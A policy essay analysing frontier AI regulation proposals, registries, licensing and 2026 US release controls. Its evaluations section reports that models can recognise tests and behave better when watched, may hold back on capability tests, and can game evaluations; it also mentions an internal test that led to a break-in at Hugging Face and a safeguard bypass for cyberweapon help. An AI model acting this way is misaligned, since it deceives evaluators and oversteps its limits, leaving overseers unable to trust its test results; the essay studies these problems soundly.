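| Compute | 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP planned | 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP used |
| Hardware | 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 118 days from 1 March | 71 million chip-hours used |
| Location | A rented datacentre in Ohio, with the owner's name | No change |
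| Intended uses | Office work, programming and scientific research | No change |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests planned for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication | Found two unknown software flaws; gave biologists no useful help with a pathogen in 200 hours of testing |
| Security of the weights | Two people must approve any copy | No change |
| Release | Planned for 1 October | Through an API only |

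An official could check several of these figures against each other. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at most, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips would perform about 1.02 × 10^26 operations in 118 days, which matches the declared compute. If Example Labs had declared half as much, the datacentre's records would show far more chip-hours than the declared compute required. The ability to make this comparison is a good reason to combine the GovAI and CNAS approaches.

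The first filing would reach the government eight months before the public could use the model. Under the 2024 registry design, Example Labs could have first filed in September.

Reports on dangerous capabilities would be the hardest to rely on. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that companies might avoid tests that could reveal risks if they had to report the results. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. A law could instead require every developer to run specific tests, but someone would first have to decide which tests are good enough.

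It is also unclear who besides the government should see such an entry. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that details of training go only to government, while information about risks, accidents and near misses also go to independent experts and to other developers. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to take part, but the two kinds of information are often hard to separate. For instance, a method for making a model obey its developer is a safety measure that can also improve the product.

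### New York's register

More than three years after these proposals, New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law that requires this, the RAISE Act, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

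New York's requirement specifies who must file and when, and the duty begins at development, earlier than in either version of Hadfield's registry. But New York registers companies, while her registry would list each model. New York's revenue threshold would also exempt a small company with a very capable model.

The law is more specific about accidents, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. That last item would be useful in a case like OpenAI's 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

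California and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could save a small state from having to gather all the information itself, but it would also let more officials see confidential information, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted to avoid.

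### Four safety standards

Information about a model is of limited use without rules for what its developer must do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed an initial set of four safety standards for frontier models, which they thought would also suit other foundation models.

Developers would first assess each model's risks by testing its capabilities and its controllability. They would test for dangerous capabilities both during training and immediately afterwards, because a training run can last for months and an ability might appear partway through. Controllability is how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Inventing facts and complying with cleverly worded harmful requests are both failures of controllability, and deceiving testers is a worse one because they may not notice it.

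The assessment would compare what people can do with the model to what they can already do without it. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger. This comparison is reasonable for any single model, but it could let the danger rise gradually, as each new model adds only a little to what the previous one made available.

Outside experts would then examine the model, especially before release. They would need experience with advanced models, enough access to test the model as users would encounter it, and enough time and money. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. They also wanted the experts to publish their results or send them to a regulator, and to be able to check updates quickly.

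The results would determine how the developer could release the model. The paper gives four levels of risk, with an example of each:

| Assessed risk | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties |
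| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Strong safeguards, such as customer checks and bans on some uses |
| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | None; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

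The lowest level is narrow. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for university credit. GPT-4 was already much more capable than the chatbot in the example, although the paper did not consider any model then in use a severe risk. If regulators had applied the example literally, most new general-purpose models would have started at the second level.

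A model at that level would face a watch period of, for example, 12 months, and could then move down to the lowest level if no clear evidence of severe risk had emerged. A developer might replace a model before its watch period ended. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was already limiting access to GPT-5.6 the following June. The restriction on weights would matter more than the end date, because nobody can recall a downloaded model if evidence of severe risk emerges late in the period.

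Whether a model belongs at the third level depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. If the vaccine assistant's developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the same model may belong at the highest level.

The paper suggests repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment after release, both regularly, such as every three months, and before any large update. Developers would also track new ways to improve a finished model and be able to withdraw it quickly. On a three-month schedule, if somebody discovered a dangerous technique the day after an assessment, the next scheduled one would be almost three months away, and incident reports would have to cover the time in between.

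Anderljung and colleagues added stricter practices that only frontier models might need. Developers could avoid large jumps in capability by limiting how far a new model's compute exceeded that of the largest model already known to be safe. They could also train smaller versions first to predict the full model's capabilities.

### The survey behind the standards

To show that experts supported these standards, Anderljung and colleagues cited a survey that two of them had helped to run. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. All but one (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, and commission outside audits and red-teaming, and 94% supported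 assessing risks before training.

Some of the other percentages in the July paper come from fewer respondents, because 20 of the statements were optional. The statement on testing models after deployment had 97% support, but only 37 respondents rated it.

The survey's organisers chose the experts for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI companies. Only 33 agreed to be named publicly, and seven of those also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the paper was partly citing its own authors' opinions.

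The sample wasn't drawn at random, so it cannot show what AI researchers in general believe, and a margin of error would mean little. It does show that people close to the companies broadly accepted these practices, which suggests the standards weren't outlandish. But respondents judged general statements about what companies should do. Someone could agree that companies should commission audits without wanting a law to require them, or without believing that current audits work.

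Respondents also supported registration less strongly than testing. Registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor", an idea that Anthropic also put forward that year, had 78% support, though the statement didn't name the state actor. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average score was 1.64 among academics and 0.87 among company staff, but this difference was not statistically significant.

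### Whether the evaluations can bear the weight

Each of the four standards depends on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. A mistaken result would assign a model the wrong risk level, so its developer would apply the wrong safeguards.

Anderljung and colleagues knew that methods for testing models for dangerous abilities were immature. In 2023, testers mostly chose an undesirable behaviour and tried whatever they could think of to provoke it. "Frontier AI Regulation" called for tests that were more standardised, objective and automatic, and that strongly indicated whether a model had a dangerous ability. A year later, McKernon and colleagues still considered capability evaluations inadequate for deciding which models to register, and preferred to rely on model size, compute and the amount of training data.

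Developers can also game the tests, sometimes unintentionally. If test questions end up in the training data, a model may learn the expected answers without becoming any safer. Fist and colleagues suggested keeping some test details secret and putting a distinctive string of text in test documents so that developers could filter those documents out of training data. Secrecy makes the tests more reliable but makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

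A more serious problem is that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

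Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. In 1,000 tests it would misbehave about five times, so the testers would report a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when the test finds a dangerous capability. If a model finds a serious software flaw during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it knew about the test. If it finds nothing, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped too early, or the model may have held back. Evaluations can therefore give good grounds for restricting a model, but much weaker grounds for declaring it safe, as the paper's lowest risk level requires.

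Testing can itself be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wanted evaluations to be safe to perform, in isolated or simulated environments if necessary. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that standard. A regulator that required more testing without checking the test environment could cause more such accidents.

Evaluations are still useful because they find some dangers, but it would be unwise to let a model's release depend on a clean result alone. Limits on access, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a model help when a test has missed something. The register has a similar advantage, because an inspector can check how many chips a company used, and where, without relying on how the model behaves.

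## The Frontier AI Regulation paper: penalties and licences

"Frontier AI Regulation" considered three ways to get developers to comply with safety standards, because a developer can agree with a standard and still skip it when a competitor is about to release a better model. A government could encourage voluntary certification, give a supervisory authority the power to punish breaches, or require a licence. Anderljung and colleagues thought a government might combine these, and they were much surer that it would have to enforce the standards somehow than that it should issue licences.

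### Certification and supervision

Under voluntary certification, an outside body checks whether a company meets a standard, and the company can show the certificate to its customers. Anderljung and colleagues thought that this would probably be too weak for frontier models, but that it could train auditors and produce test methods for a later law to use. European product-safety law has relied on technical standards since the 1980s. The law may require a product to be "sufficiently robust", and the standards specify what that means.

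The White House was reportedly considering a slightly stronger arrangement in August 2026, modelled on FINRA, according to *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). FINRA is a private body that American stockbrokers have to join and pay for. It can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

A supervisory authority would have legal powers of enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues took most of their examples from finance. American and European regulators publish the names and offences of people they punish for insider trading, and the SEC can bar people from serving as directors of publicly traded companies. An AI authority might publish breaches, impose fines and, in the worst cases, exclude a developer from the market. The paper's example of such a case is a company that ignores explicit instructions from the regulator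 and repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping the required tests and releasing a model a month early. If the authority catches one such breach in five, the fine has to exceed $250 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. Barring executives from the industry might work better, because a company can treat a fine as a business cost, but its managers can't easily dismiss the loss of their careers that way.

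### Deployment and development licences

To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a model met the safety standards before releasing it widely. The developer would lose the licence if it stopped complying. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the approval of medicines. They thought a deployment licence might come too late for the most dangerous models, and suggested that a development licence could be "a useful complement".

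One reason to license the development of models, and not only their deployment, was that thieves might steal a model before its release. Another was that developers use their models long before they launch them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, and its staff and outside testers worked with the model during those seven months. A company might also never release a model and instead use it to invent things to sell, in which case a deployment licence would not apply to it.

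The paper's suggested conditions for a development licence mostly concern the developer, which would have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. A regulator could check all of this before the model existed. This resolves the puzzle in Altman's remark to Senator Hawley about tests that a model must pass before training, when there is no model yet to test.

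| Precedent | What needs permission | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Running a bank | Licensing the developer |
| Medicines | Selling a tested drug | Licensing the release of one model |
| Experimental aircraft | Test flights, under special restrictions | Testing a model before release |
| US Select Agent Program | Holding, using or transferring certain pathogens and toxins | Holding the weights of a dangerous model |

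The paper cites experimental aircraft and the Select Agent Program as precedents for regulating development, but they support it only partly. A builder can finish an experimental aircraft before getting the certificate it needs to fly. The Select Agent Program covers listed organisms and toxins that officials already know to be dangerous, whereas nobody knows what a planned model will be able to do. Nuclear power is a closer match. American law has traditionally required a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, partly because a design is much easier to change before construction begins.

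Anderljung and colleagues considered licences justified only for the riskiest activities, when evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate. They did not want to license the models of 2023 because they thought doing so could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They cite two polls in which 52% of Americans in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023 supported some form of advance approval. They don't say how much evidence of danger would justify licensing, or who would decide when to introduce it.

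### Preventing capture

The paper warns that rules written too early could fix bad practices in place, and could even burden research on making AI safer. It also warns that an agency without enough experts would depend on the companies for its information, which makes regulatory capture more likely. Anderljung and colleagues listed several remedies in a footnote:

- let many different interest groups take part in writing the rules;
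- rely on independent experts, and reassess the rules regularly;
- make former regulators wait before they work for companies they regulated;
- rotate staff between jobs in the agency.

These are standard remedies, but some would make it harder to hire the experts. An engineer who can earn far more at an AI company may not join an agency if she has to stay out of the industry for two years after she leaves. Rotation would also waste training, since someone who has just learned how to test models for biological dangers would have to move to another job. The agency could offer higher pay, but Congress would have to provide the money.

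Frontier AI Regulation suggests subsidies and other help for smaller developers to keep licences from protecting the largest companies. Subsidies can pay for audits but don't shorten the wait for a decision, and that wait was a major objection to the licence Altman proposed.

Anderljung and colleagues declined to say which agency should have these powers, although they called that "of course a very important question". The choice would affect, among other things, how openly decisions were explained, since health regulators are used to publishing their reasons and intelligence agencies are not. It could also affect how strictly the powers were used, because an agency that promotes exports may be reluctant to hold back a product that could sell abroad.

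Schuett and Anderljung, who both helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, later considered how detailed the rules should be. Their 2024 paper with colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, recommended that governments begin with broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, watch closely how companies apply them, and make the rules more specific as regulators learn more. It argued that developers were best placed to invent safety practices, and that a regulator could judge those practices before it knew enough to prescribe its own.

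A standard as general as "safe and secure" makes sense for a supervisory authority, which can discuss a company's methods with it over several years. It is riskier for a licence, because a developer refused on that ground would have little indication of what to correct, and a court would have little to review.

### Could a government enforce a licence?

In June 2023, a month before the paper appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would fail. Criminals could train a model without a licence, they wrote, and although a government could monitor datacentres, it would have to monitor more and more of them as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, which its developer had trained on 384 chips for 60 days. That is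 about 553,000 chip-hours, which would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at Amazon's prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, and large customers usually pay less.

Falcon was far weaker than the models anyone wanted to license, so its low cost doesn't show that the threshold was already unenforceable. The fall in training costs over time is the stronger part of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after eight and a half years. The cost of training language models may be falling faster. If better algorithms halve it every eight months, as Anson Ho estimated in 2024, the same fall would take about four and a half years.

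"Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". That is probably right, but a few years could be valuable if people used them to improve defences. Software companies could fix the flaws that a new model can find, and firms that make DNA to order could learn to screen out dangerous sequences.

Development licences are harder to enforce than deployment licences, because training can take place out of public view. A company that sells access to a model has to advertise it, so officials can find an unlicensed product by searching online. Deployment licences are hard to enforce mainly when somebody posts a model's weights anonymously or from abroad.

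Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. This could happen even if nobody could enforce the law, as they also claimed, because honest start-ups might obey it while criminals ignored it. The public would then have less competition and be little safer.

One worry about concentration was that many organisations would rely on the same model and share its mistakes. Suppose ten employers use different tools to screen job applications, and each tool has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular candidate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same tool, it could be as high as 30%. This problem is serious, but licensing frontier models would add little to it, because employers don't need the most capable models to sort applications and could choose among many unlicensed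 ones.

### Howard's objection about unequal access

On 10 July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a long reply to the paper, on which he had given feedback. Howard (2023) compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can make any of them impossible to misuse. He argued that a regulator that insisted on safe models would therefore have to deny the public direct access to them. People would get a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the companies' staff could use the full model, adapt it and use it to build the next one.

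If AI became extremely powerful, Howard argued, this difference in access could make a few companies stronger than governments. Everyone else would have good reason to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or spend about $100 million on a model of their own. People would also compete to control the licensing board, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. He favored releasing models openly, so that far more people could find dangers and defend against them.

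Under the four levels of risk that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, a developer could publish the weights of a model that was very unlikely to cause severe harm. Howard's argument therefore applies fully only to riskier models, and for those the choice is harder than he suggests. Open access probably helps defenders with software, because a company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within days. It helps much less against a new virus, because a vaccine takes months to produce and distribute even if thousands of scientists have the same model as the attacker.

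Unequal access remains a strong concern, and a development licence might make it worse by limiting who can train a full model. A deployment licence also creates some inequality, because a company that fails to get one can still use its model internally. Deleting the most dangerous models, which the paper suggests considering, would prevent this, but few companies would readily destroy a model that may have cost $100 million and could still be very useful.

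Howard also objected specifically to development licences. He wrote that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He wanted governments to regulate risky uses, such as connecting AI to medical equipment or chemical laboratories, and to hold people liable for the harm they cause.

The internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for this view. Howard could reply that a test is a use, but then the law would have to cover use inside the developer's own laboratory as well as use by hospitals, banks and other customers. His proposal could be extended to dangerous tests without requiring a licence for the training run, so the incident supports some regulation of development more clearly than a development licence.

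### How well the comparison with medicines works

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, uses "approval regulation" for systems such as drug approval, in which the government's permission depends on the results of required experiments. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found several reasons why a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly.

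A medicine is a fixed product, with a known molecule and dose. A developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers can retrain it or connect it to other software, so it is unclear exactly what an agency would be approving. The risks are also harder to estimate. A clinical trial might find that 2% of patients develop a rash, but no similar trial can measure how likely an AI catastrophe is. A model can also harm people who have never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms the people who take it.

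That last difference makes the FDA a poor template, but it supports stricter regulation, because someone who takes a risky drug may at least have agreed to the risk. The other two are obstacles to a deployment licence, because a model could pass its tests and then change, or be dangerous in a way the tests didn't measure. An agency could approve a range of changes in advance and require new tests for any others, but it would have to know which changes matter.

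A development licence avoids the problem of defining the finished product because it is issued before the product exists. The agency would judge the company's security and plans, so it couldn't promise the public that the resulting model was safe.

Guha, Lawrence and their co-authors compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and saw problems with all four. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on their work, warned that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the agencies that already oversee particular industries. A bank using a licensed model, for example, might receive conflicting instructions from its banking regulator and the AI agency. The brief preferred reports of harmful incidents and private audits under government supervision, because these would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without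 drastically increasing staff.

Incident reports are a sensible first step and could provide the evidence that Anderljung and colleagues wanted before licences were introduced. They work best for frequent, small-scale harms, such as bad medical advice. The first report of a catastrophe could come too late, so officials would have to learn from near misses, which companies would often rather not report.

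### Limits in American law

A US licensing agency would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a January 2024 article by Gregory Smith in the legal publication Lawfare, discusses some of the problems. The most basic is that the president can't create a licensing regime by decree. The government needs either an existing law that gives it the power or a new one from Congress, as a June 2026 analysis in Just Security noted.

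With a new law, the agency would normally have to publish draft rules, invite comments and respond to them. This often takes more than a year, and the models may have changed by then. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, but developers and the public would then lose a chance to point out mistakes.

The Constitution also forbids the government to take away property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. A company that already holds a licence can generally claim this protection, but one that only hopes to get a licence has a weaker claim. A statute should therefore specify when a developer becomes entitled to deploy its model. A company that has spent $100 million on training under a development licence would argue that it had earned the right to a decision on clear grounds.

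Free speech is a larger obstacle for open models. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require an export licence for publishing encryption source code, because this amounted to censorship in advance. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Model weights are a harder case because they are long lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left little room for federal regulation of open models.

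The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor had to decide quickly, then either permit the film or go to court, where the government had to prove its case. For AI, these protections would mainly restrict licences to publish weights. A licence to train a model would raise the issue less directly, because a company that keeps its model private hasn't published anything.

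### How the government controlled releases in 2026

The United States began to control AI model releases in 2026 without passing a licensing law. On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they and officials would choose together.

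The order's threshold is narrower than the one in the July 2023 paper. It concerns cyberattacks, so a model that could design a biological virus but was poor at hacking might not be covered. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights nevertheless argued that a compulsory system could be built on a government test for dangerous abilities.

Although the order disclaimed compulsory licensing, the government had other legal powers, and it used one ten days later. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to them, including that of its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew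 both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it help with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

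Rozenshtein thought the Commerce Department was probably relying on export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first consulting the public. Under that law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. The law would fit a transfer of model weights fairly well, but Anthropic's customers never received the weights; they sent questions to its computers and got answers back. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the law "a strained fit", partly because the answers a user might get do not exist yet, and the department had previously said that potential access was not an export.

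The department later let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and then lifted the controls on both models (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), ending a 19-day shutdown.

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after the government asked it not to release the model more widely. Officials approved a broad launch by 8 July. Adam Conner described both cases in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. He made the same argument in Lawfare that October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) added that it was still unclear which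 models the government's framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

Conner's description is fair, but Anthropic faced a legal order, while OpenAI accepted a request. OpenAI's case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. But it accepted two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, when few companies would have wanted to risk refusing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government had acted after the release and without clear rules.

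### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

A licence gives a regulator power over a company, and a good licensing law also limits that power. American drug law has examples of such limits.

| Safeguard | New medicine | Frontier AI model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The law lists the grounds for refusal | The NSA's threshold is classified and the framework is secret |
| Deadline | 180 days, unless the company agrees to more | Up to 30 days of government access, but no stated deadline for a decision |
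| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then a federal appeals court | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |

The White House finished its framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The AI Now Institute reported that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out. Even fair rules can favour large companies if they are secret, because a newcomer can't design a model to meet criteria it has never seen.

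Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government refused to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The framework may contain criteria and deadlines that the participating companies know about, but outsiders can't check whether officials follow them.

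Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could learn what to practise from a published hacking test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the test methods classified. Export rules for encryption long worked this way. Companies knew how strong a code could be before they needed permission to export it, but the government didn't reveal how it broke codes.

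The 30-day limit in the executive order is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the government's access before a model goes to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that step and a public launch, and it does not specify what happens if the reviewers have not finished.

An appeal would be difficult too. The order expressly gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. A company that receives an export-control letter can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but the law exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. The company could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution, but that would be slow and expensive while its main product is off the market.

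Anderljung and colleagues wanted rigorous and fair procedures for classifying risks, but their discussion of licences includes no deadline or right of appeal. A law that followed the paper closely could therefore have left developers with some of the same complaints.

De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons, and wants a model to go on sale automatically when the review period ends, unless officials can invoke a specific legal power to stop it. If reviewers needed 40 days and had only 30, a dangerous model could be on sale for ten days before they finished, and nobody could recall its weights if the developer had published them. Drug law has the opposite default, which would keep a harmless model off the market for as long as the agency liked. Congress could let officials extend the review only if they persuaded a judge, as the Supreme Court required of film censors, but the judge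 would then have to understand the evidence within days.

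## What Google, Anthropic, IBM and Meta proposed instead

Other large developers did not join OpenAI and Microsoft in asking for licences in 2023. Google and IBM wanted existing regulators to police how people use AI. Anthropic wanted developers to tell the government about large training runs before starting them, and Meta wanted to keep publishing its models' weights. Google and Anthropic set out their views in comments to the NTIA, which also received OpenAI's licensing proposal that June. The agency received more than 1,450 comments, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

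### Google's hub and spokes

Three days after Altman's testimony, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced a rival plan in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023). Google's white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the agencies already overseeing banks, hospitals and other industries apply their existing powers to AI. Each agency would explain how its rules applied to AI and report regularly on where it lacked the capacity to enforce them.

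Companies with high-risk systems would have to document the intended uses and known risks, have "independent internal or external" experts assess the system, and disclose the results, so a company could use its own staff for the assessment. A company that broke the rules would get a reasonable chance to fix the violation before it faced a penalty.

Google defined a high-risk system by its intended application. A general-purpose model isn't intended for any one application, so the duties for high-risk systems would mostly have fallen on whoever built a medical or financial product on it.

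In June Google told the NTIA that it supported a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as NIST would inform the sector regulators, "rather than a 'Department of AI,'" according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). Walker favored this approach because AI would affect so many industries that regulators needed to understand each one, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*.

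This argument is good where the harm depends on the setting. NIST could give a banking regulator and the FDA the same method for measuring how often a model is wrong. But the banking regulator knows when a pattern of refused loans amounts to discrimination, and the FDA knows how many missed tumours are too many. A new AI agency would have to learn both, and would probably argue with the two older agencies over jurisdiction.

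The weaker part of the plan is its central agency, NIST, which writes standards but can't make anyone follow them. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* raised this objection at the time. If the banking regulator ignored NIST's guidance, NIST could do little.

Some dangers also fall outside any single industry. OpenAI told the NTIA that foundation models needed attention to safety whatever field people used them in. No sector regulator supervises someone at home who asks a chatbot for help with a virus. Google suggested export controls on AI software that posed a security risk, but these would not have covered an American using an American service. Public Knowledge (2023), a consumer group, proposed what seems the natural compromise of keeping the sector regulators for immediate harms and adding a central AI regulator with a view of the whole field.

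The R Street Institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* supported Google on different grounds. It objected that would-be regulators treated AI as "guilty until proven innocent" and would require costly certification before sale. This describes licensing fairly, but it also describes vaccine approval, so whether it is a good objection depends on the product.

Google's position suited its business. In May 2023 it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Altman's proposal would not have required a licence for GPT-4, so Google might have needed one to surpass a product that OpenAI was already selling. Google also sold AI through its cloud service, and its own plan would have placed many of the duties on those customers. People at Google did not all take the same position, though, as two of its DeepMind researchers co-wrote the July paper that discussed licences.

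Google has since kept much the same view. In March 2025, in comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, it asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It also argued that a developer often can't see how customers use its model.

### IBM's rules for uses

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified alongside Altman at the May hearing and disagreed with him. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for "the deployment of AI in specific use cases" rather than for "the technology itself".

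Under her plan, the law would define which uses were high-risk and apply the strictest rules to those. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the likely effects on the public, test for bias, and attest that they had done so.

When Senator Graham asked whether there should be an agency for AI, Montgomery said she didn't think so and that the country should build on its existing regulators. He then asked whether AI tools should need a licence. She said some potentially should, and returned to the need to define risks. Her answer is compatible with licensing a dangerous use, such as diagnosing patients without a doctor, but hard to reconcile with licensing a general model.

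IBM soon hardened its position. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that IBM and Google strongly opposed a single AI "super regulator" in comments to the White House that July. In September IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged senators to support open innovation in AI instead of a licensing regime.

The case for regulating uses is that the rules apply where harm occurs. A small, old program that rejects job applicants because of their race does real damage, but no compute threshold would have covered it. Congress could also have started at once, since discrimination and consumer laws already covered some of these uses.

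Supporters of licensing can reply that some faults are in the model, and that only its developer can fix them. If 1,000 companies build hiring tools on one model and each spends $20,000 testing its own, they spend $20 million in total, largely on finding the same flaw, and then all have to ask the developer to repair it. Lawmakers can list known high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, but not uses that nobody has discovered yet. A rule about uses also does little to stop criminals, who would ignore requirements such as impact assessments.

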